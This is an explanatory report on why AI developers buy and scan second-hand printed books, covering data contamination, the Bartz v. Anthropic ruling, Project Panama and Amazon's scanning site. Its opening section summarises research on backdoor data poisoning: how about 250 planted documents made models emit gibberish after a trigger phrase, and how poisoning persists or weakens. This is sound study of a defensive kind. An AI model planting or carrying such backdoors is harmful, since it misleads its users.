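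ISBNdb also advertised old books as "structurally clean of modern poisoning tools", according to TechSpot. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes one aim of data poisoning as planting a backdoor, a phrase that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise would not.

According to The Next Web, ISBNdb supported its argument with research suggesting that 250 to 500 documents could plant a backdoor in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The largest training set in that research, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), had 260 billion tokens. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular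 phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest training set.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety rules. Earlier researchers had found such behaviour harder to plant. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, and the backdoor has to survive later training. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

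*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a different attack, in which planted comments in public discussions favour one answer over another. The comments shifted the answers of models of every size tested. After training on instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The danger to a commercial model is therefore hard to estimate from either study.

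If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the training set, adding three million old books to a web crawl gives no protection, because every poisoned page is still there. The books would help only if they replaced the web pages, and they contain only 1% to 2% as many tokens as a large training set. ISBNdb was right that its books would be safe, but a model trained on them and the web would be about as exposed as one trained on the web alone.

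Printing itself also gives some protection, whatever the book's age. The Next Web describes poisoning tools that insert characters that people can read normally but models can't. OCR software works from the visible shapes of letters, so hidden characters would not survive printing and scanning. Planted sentences would survive, but readers would see them too.

### Other text from before ChatGPT

Anyone can download Common Crawl's old snapshots for free. Their dates are as reliable as a printing date, as long as the archive keeps the copies unchanged. Most of the crawls in FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, are from before ChatGPT. If the crawls are roughly equal in size, FineWeb holds at least 7.5 trillion tokens of filtered text from before the cutoff, or 10 to 19 times as much as the three million books would yield.

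Those pre-ChatGPT pages are also about as free of language-model text as old books are. The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged a few of them, but almost all of those flags were probably mistakes, judging by Visokay and colleagues' check of old pages with a better detector. Old crawls do contain more machine translation than books, especially in small languages, so print has a real advantage in those languages.

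Libraries have already scanned far more books than anyone is reported to be buying. HathiTrust, a digital library run by research universities, held more than 18 million volumes in 2024, and Google had scanned over 40 million titles by 2019. The token estimates below again assume 130,000 or 246,000 tokens per book.

| Source | Size | Tokens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported second-hand purchases | 3 million books | 0.4–0.7 trillion | Buying and scanning |
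| FineWeb's text from before ChatGPT | – | At least 7.5 trillion | Developers already have it |
| HathiTrust, public domain in the US | 6.7 million volumes | 0.9–1.6 trillion | Mostly old books; limits on some scans |
| HathiTrust, other volumes | 11.3 million volumes | 1.5–2.8 trillion | Copyright |
| Google Books | 40 million titles | 5.2–9.8 trillion | Copyright; Google holds the scans |

The collections overlap, because many of HathiTrust's volumes are Google scans, so their totals can't be added together.

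Developers can use the public-domain books in these libraries, but they mostly can't use the larger part that is still in copyright. The Harvard collection is in the public domain. The Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* explains that the team used HathiTrust's records to identify public-domain volumes, and that half of the material is in languages other than English. The reported orders are for books from 1970 onward, nearly all still in copyright. HathiTrust may well have a scan of the same regional history that a German dealer sold in May, but it can't simply give a developer the text.

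An e-book from before 2022 has the same words as the printed edition, without the OCR errors that scanning introduces. However, a publisher can update the file without a visible trace, so the buyer needs a copy saved before the cutoff. Stores also usually license e-books instead of selling them. Creative Commons noted in 2024 that books remained difficult to obtain for training despite the growth of e-book sales. Many of the older titles in the dealers' orders probably never had a digital edition.

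### Newer text after filtering

Detectors offer a way to use recent writing. Suppose that a share a of a collection is AI-generated, and that the detector catches a share t of it and wrongly flags a share f of the human text. After the developer deletes everything flagged, the AI-generated share of what remains is

a(1 − t) / [a(1 − t) + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

Suppose a quarter of the collection is AI-generated and the detector wrongly removes 1% of the human text (f = 1%). If it misses 1% of the AI text, 0.3% of what remains is AI-generated. If it misses 29%, the worst result in Epoch AI's tests of imitated styles, the share is 8.9%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several detectors and found that Pangram's was nearly perfect on medium and long texts. If the AI text were ordinary and the detector that good, filtered pages from 2026 would be almost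 as clean as old print and would contain facts from 2026.

Chakrabarty and colleagues checked only 15,000 books because they could not afford the computation to check more. At 130,000 tokens each, those books contain about 2 billion tokens. Qwen3's training set is 18,000 times as large. A big developer could afford to check much more and might train its own cheaper detector, but that detector would probably be less accurate. Filtering also removes some human writing by mistake. If the mistakes fall mainly on unusual styles, filtering could remove the variety that the developer wanted to protect.

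### The comparison with low-background steel

People who value old text often compare it to low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945, the air carried traces of radioactive fallout into the steel. Makers of instruments that measure very faint radiation needed shielding without those traces, so they salvaged older steel, often from scrapped or sunken ships. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) applied the comparison to media archives more than a year before the reports about second-hand books. It pointed out that both materials have a clear point in time after which new production could not avoid contamination.

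The dividing line is real for both steel and text, but the second point holds only for steel. Every furnace drew on the same air, whereas an author can still write a book without a language model. New clean text keeps appearing, but it is hard to recognise. A date is therefore more useful for text than for steel, since a laboratory can measure the radioactivity of any piece of metal, but no detector can tell for certain whether a person or a language model wrote a page.

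A plate of old steel can shield only one instrument at a time, but a single scan of a book can be used in any number of training runs. Companies that keep their scans private may still each buy a copy. A little contaminated steel can also spoil a sensitive measurement, while the experiments with real web text suggest that a much larger share of AI writing does modest harm to a model.

Fallout declined after countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and ordinary modern steel is now good enough for most instruments. But the share of AI-generated text on the web is still rising. That makes old text more useful as a reference over time, though unlike steel, it also goes out of date.

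### When print has an advantage

A developer that wanted only text free of AI writing would start with old web crawls and the Harvard volumes, which need no scanning. It would have no reason to cut up a 1985 law textbook to scan it until it had used those sources. Large developers presumably used them long ago, and another copy of the same text has little value to them, however clean it is.

Old print is therefore more useful to a developer than other old text in two situations. The first is when nobody has put the text online, so it is new to the developer. The second is when a digital copy exists that the developer can't lawfully get, but dealers sell the printed book. Whether the buyer may then scan it is a separate legal question. An unsold regional history may fit both descriptions, and it would be just as useful to the developer if the web contained no AI writing.

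Cleanness could still affect which books a developer buys. A developer choosing between a travel guide from 2015 and a self-published one from 2025 has good reason to suspect that the newer one contains AI-generated text, even though the opening hours it lists are more likely to be right.

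## The reasons found in the buyers' own records

Anthropic seems to be the only buyer of printed books whose internal discussions of the purchases are public. They became public through *Bartz v. Anthropic*, first in Judge Alsup's June 2025 ruling and then in more than 4,000 pages of documents that the court unsealed in January 2026. They show that Anthropic wanted good writing and less legal trouble. One news report says executives also hoped to address model collapse, but it quotes no document. Other suspected buyers have said very little, so one can only infer their motives from what they ordered.

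### From pirated files to paper

Anthropic began collecting books three years before it bought them in bulk. It downloaded its three pirated collections between early 2021 and July 2022. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could have bought books from the start but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

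Judge Alsup wrote that as Anthropic trained successive models, it became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. The alternatives he listed were hiring writers to produce good examples, having engineers improve bad ones, and spending more on energy for extra training. He did not compare prices, and at that stage Anthropic had paid nothing for its books, so his remark is not evidence that second-hand books are cheap training data.

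He also found that Anthropic came to value books for their "good writing", of the kind "an editor would approve of". The company wanted Claude to write accurately and compellingly, and books offered reliable facts, orderly analysis and absorbing stories. This account probably leans towards the authors. Anthropic had asked for a ruling without a trial, so the judge had to read the evidence in the authors' favour, and they wanted to show that the company sought their creative expression, which copyright protects, rather than unprotected facts. But the phrases about good writing come from an exhibit in the case, not from the authors' argument.

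The quantities he mentioned also suggest that Anthropic cared about what the books contained. He reasoned that a model trained mostly on other text would still need hundreds of thousands of books. At 130,000 tokens each, half a million books come to 65 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of a training set as large as Qwen3's, far too little to make up for running out of web text.

Over time, Anthropic became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had managed partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. That spring he sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. His team turned to distributors and retailers of printed books instead. The judge thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept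 talking, as another large technology company soon did with one publisher.

Anthropic stopped relying on pirated files out of legal caution, and it probably bought paper books instead of licences to avoid long negotiations. A wish to avoid AI-generated text explains neither choice. Anthropic had downloaded all the pirated collections before ChatGPT came out, so their text was as free of chatbot writing as any second-hand book. A publisher's file of a 2015 title would have been just as free of it.

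Judge Alsup's 32-page ruling contains nothing about AI-generated text in training data or a shortage of web text. That is only weak evidence that Anthropic ignored these problems, because he was deciding a copyright dispute and did not need to list every reason Anthropic had for buying books.

### Why the court allowed the scanning

Fair use is a rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies. Judge Alsup assessed the copies made for training, the scans of purchased books and the pirated library separately. The US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a short summary of the case, gives these results:

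| Factor | Copies made for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Outcome | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

In ruling on the scans, Judge Alsup started from the fact that Anthropic had bought the paper books. American law lets the owner of a lawful copy keep it, resell it or throw it away, a principle called the first-sale doctrine. Anthropic replaced each paper copy with a digital one that took up less space and that its staff could search. The number of copies stayed the same, the text did not change, and there was no evidence that the files had left the company. The authors objected that they might have charged more for a digital copy. The judge assumed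 that they could have, but held that copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

Destroying the books strengthened Anthropic's defence, but the judge did not rule that a company that kept the paper would lose. He compared the case with earlier ones in which the number of copies had grown by at least one, and found Anthropic's use "even more clearly transformative". Anthropic may also have cut the books up simply to save time and money. TechSpot reports that Datamation, a scanning firm mentioned in the case, offers both destructive and non-destructive scanning, and that cutting off the spine is faster and cheaper.

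The ruling gives a developer a strong reason to prefer paper. It can buy a second-hand book for a few dollars and make a digital text from it without asking or paying the author, whereas an e-book usually comes with licence terms. Piracy was much more expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 500,000 works, or $3,000 each. At an assumed $10 per book for buying and scanning, the payment for one pirated work would have covered 300 printed ones. The judge wrote that buying a book after pirating it would not remove the company's liability, though it might reduce the damages.

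His reasoning also depends on each scan staying with the company that bought the printed book. A firm that scanned a book once and sold the file to five developers would be distributing new copies, which Anthropic had not done. Five developers that want the same regional history therefore have a legal reason to buy five copies, even though one scan would give them all the same text.

Anthropic bought its first millions of books before the ruling, so it was taking a legal risk. Buyers in 2026 could rely on the ruling, and ISBNdb's withdrawn sales material pointed to the same reasoning. But the ruling came from one trial judge, the parties settled before an appeal could test it, and it applies only American law. A company that scans books in China or Germany would need a different legal basis.

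### Project Panama

The Washington Post described Anthropic's scanning programme, Project Panama, in January 2026, soon after the court unsealed the documents. A planning document excerpted in Price (2026), *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, defined the project as an effort "to destructively scan all the books in the world" and added that Anthropic did not want this known. Within about a year, the company had spent tens of millions of dollars, often buying books in batches of tens of thousands. Its suppliers included the used-book retailers Better World Books and World of Books. Staff also discussed approaching libraries, including one that was "chronically underfunded", but the outcome is unclear from the documents.

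*Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that the planners estimated the number of different books in the world at about 130 million. Google had published the same figure in 2010, and Turvey may have brought it with him. According to a scanning company's proposal, Anthropic wanted to convert 500,000 to two million books in six months. Even at the faster rate, 130 million would take more than 32 years. Scanning "all the books in the world" was therefore more an ambition than a scheduled goal, but the phrase describes a company trying to build a complete library. Judge Alsup found the same intention in Anthropic's plan to "store everything forever", including books it had decided not to train on.

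The clearest complaint about web text in the unsealed files comes from one of Anthropic's founders. Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* reports that the founder suggested books could teach a model "how to write well" rather than to imitate "low quality internet speak". The Washington Post dated the document to January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. People had written nearly all the text on the web by then, so the founder was complaining mainly about how people write online. A well-edited book would solve that problem whether it was printed in 1985 or 2025.

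The remark also came before the first paper on model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues published later in 2023. Anthropic's staff might have noticed the problem earlier, but the quoted words don't refer to it.

News reports have sometimes attributed such remarks to the wrong company. Landymore writes that Anthropic's leaders considered books "essential", but the Post had found that word in a 2024 Meta email, where it referred to keeping up with rivals.

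### The claim about model collapse

Only one report attributes the contamination argument to Anthropic's own planners. In *Project Panama*, published by Euronews in August 2026, Saueurs writes that internal planning documents "suggest" that executives expected the project to improve Claude's writing and address model collapse. He does not quote or identify any document that mentions model collapse, and none seems to be publicly available. The Washington Post's January account, the source of many of his details, does not mention model collapse.

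His errors about dates are another reason for caution. He dates the unsealing to late July 2026, six months too late, and writes that Anthropic had agreed to the settlement the month before, but it agreed in August 2025. He also presents the founder's remark about internet speak as part of Project Panama, which began a year after the remark.

By August, newspapers had been citing model collapse as the reason for book purchases for several weeks, so Saueurs may have read that explanation back into the files. He could still be right, since few people can have read all 4,000 pages. Model collapse was well known among AI researchers by early 2024, and a planning document that listed every advantage of books might well have included it. But the claim deserves little weight until someone produces the passage. The passage would also need to show how much model collapse mattered to the decision to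 spend tens of millions of dollars, because the document could have listed it as a minor advantage.

### Which books Anthropic acquired

Purchases can test a stated motive, because buyers with different motives should want different books:

| Motive | Books the buyer would want |
|---|---|
| Avoiding AI-generated text | Any book printed before the cutoff, and few printed after it |
| Finding more text | Any book it does not already hold, whatever the date |
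| Improving a model's writing | Well-edited books, including new ones |
| Building a complete library | One copy of every title |
| Replacing pirated files | Titles it already holds without permission |

A company can have several of these motives at once, so a purchase that fits one does not rule out the others. The timing of the downloads is better evidence of motive. Anthropic's pirated downloads all came before ChatGPT's release, as did Meta's first download of Library Genesis, in October 2022. According to The Washington Post, OpenAI told a court that it had deleted its own copy before ChatGPT came out. All three companies wanted books when there was hardly any AI-generated text to avoid, so contamination did not create the demand, though it could have given them an additional reason later.

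Judge Alsup listed nine books by the plaintiffs among Anthropic's scans, and two of them are too new for a cutoff at the start of 2022. Kirk Wallace Johnson's *The Fishermen and the Dragon* came out in 2022, and Andrea Bartz's novel *The Spare Room* came out in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. If Anthropic had a rule against such books, it did not apply the rule when buying.

Anthropic already had pirated copies of every book on the list except the three newest, *The Fishermen and the Dragon*, *The Spare Room* and Bartz's *We Were Never Here* (2021). In this small sample, scanning therefore gave the company lawful copies of older books it already held and new text from recent ones. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the company had bought old books for their age.

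Nine books out of millions are too few to establish a pattern, and authors who sue tend to be alive and recently published. Anthropic could also have received newer titles in mixed lots and left them out of training. However, when Judge Alsup described how its engineers chose books, he mentioned language, subject and whether the author was famous, but not the date. Even a company worried about AI-generated text might have accepted *The Spare Room*, since a novel by an established author from a major publisher was very likely to be human-written in 2023.

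### Amazon's scanning site

Amazon's book purchases became public in August, when Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media published an investigation. In July a bookseller had received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace that does not reveal the buyer. Maiberg supplied an Apple tracking device, and the bookseller put it in one of the books. The book flew from California to Milwaukee, spent about two weeks in a distributor's warehouse in Wisconsin, and then went by road to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. Amazon prints books on demand in one part of that building and cuts up and scans books in another, called VGT3.

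Amazon told Maiberg that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". Amazon did not say which AI products were involved, according to eWeek's *Amazon Is Reportedly Buying and Destroying Books to Feed Its AI*. The statement fits every motive in the table. Maiberg's article mentions model collapse as one reason printed books are valuable, but Amazon did not give that reason.

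An Amazon worker gave a fuller description in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. Many of the first books to arrive were brand new, and others looked like discarded library stock. There were German and Russian books, British government papers, and whole pallets of Japanese books, many still sealed. The worker had heard that staff in the next area scanned the barcodes to remove duplicates and books that Amazon did not need.

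Sealed books may not be recent, because unsold stock can stay in its wrapping for years. If many of them were recent, their arrival would be evidence against a strict cutoff. The variety is consistent with a company collecting as widely as possible, and the British papers are an odd choice for one that mainly wants polished prose. All of this evidence comes from one anonymous person who unpacked boxes and did not know how Amazon chose its books.

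The worker estimated that the site had 20 to 25 scanners. If each scanned a book in three minutes, the speed GeekWeek reported for a 300-page volume, the site could process 16,000 to 20,000 books in a 40-hour week, or roughly 800,000 to a million a year. One site of this size could account for a large part of the worldwide trade that the German bookseller guessed at, although there is no evidence that his books went there.

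Maiberg thinks the barcode scanning further supports the booksellers' theory that AI companies are working through the list of ISBNs. In the passage FlowingData quotes, one bookseller adds that the very large orders never included rare books without an ISBN. The barcodes alone are weak evidence, because any buyer would want to avoid scanning the same book twice. The rejection of books that Amazon "didn't need" is stronger evidence if it means more than removing duplicates, since staff would then need a list of wanted titles. That list could contain every ISBN, or only those from before 2022.

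Booksellers also told Maiberg that the buyers did not seem to care about prices. A company that wanted only text free of AI writing could choose the cheapest books of the right age, because any book of that age would do. Paying whatever a dealer asks makes more sense for someone who wants a particular title, whether for its contents or to fill a gap in a collection.

### What the other buyers have said

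Anthropic told Sataua in July 2026 that it buys books through regular commercial markets, and that none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. The statement confirms that the company still buys books but does not explain why. It also does not rule out that Anthropic bought most of the books in the reported orders, since a 1985 law textbook, for example, is neither rare nor antiquarian.

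Zoom Books denied that it was buying for AI companies and told SRF that its German orders were normal recycling and trading. If that is true, the orders may not be evidence of anything about AI developers. A dealer with a large online catalogue can make money from titles that sell once in several years if it buys them cheaply enough. But trading could also include selling to a company that scans books, and it is not clear from SRF's story where the books went. The German orders are therefore poor evidence for any motive, including the one in the July headlines.

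The request from 2077AI fits the contamination argument best. Its titles covered subjects from business to medicine, but most were published in 2020 and 2021. In the summer of 2026, a buyer who only wanted recent research would probably have asked for books from 2023 to 2025 as well.

The focus on 2020 and 2021 has other possible explanations. Academic books take a few years to reach the second-hand market, so a buyer of used copies might concentrate on those years for that reason alone. The list may also have been part of a larger order, with other years in other spreadsheets. Pieter de Vries, the Dutch dealer who received it, sells old and rare books. He said several other Dutch antiquarian dealers had received the same request, so the sender seems to have written to many dealers without checking what they sold.

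The purpose is also uncertain. According to SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), 2077AI describes itself as a non-profit foundation in Singapore that builds open datasets and benchmarks. It might have wanted the books for training or for writing benchmark questions. No buyer seems to have disclosed more since August. In late October, SmarterArticles still relied on Fortune's July reporting for its account of the request.
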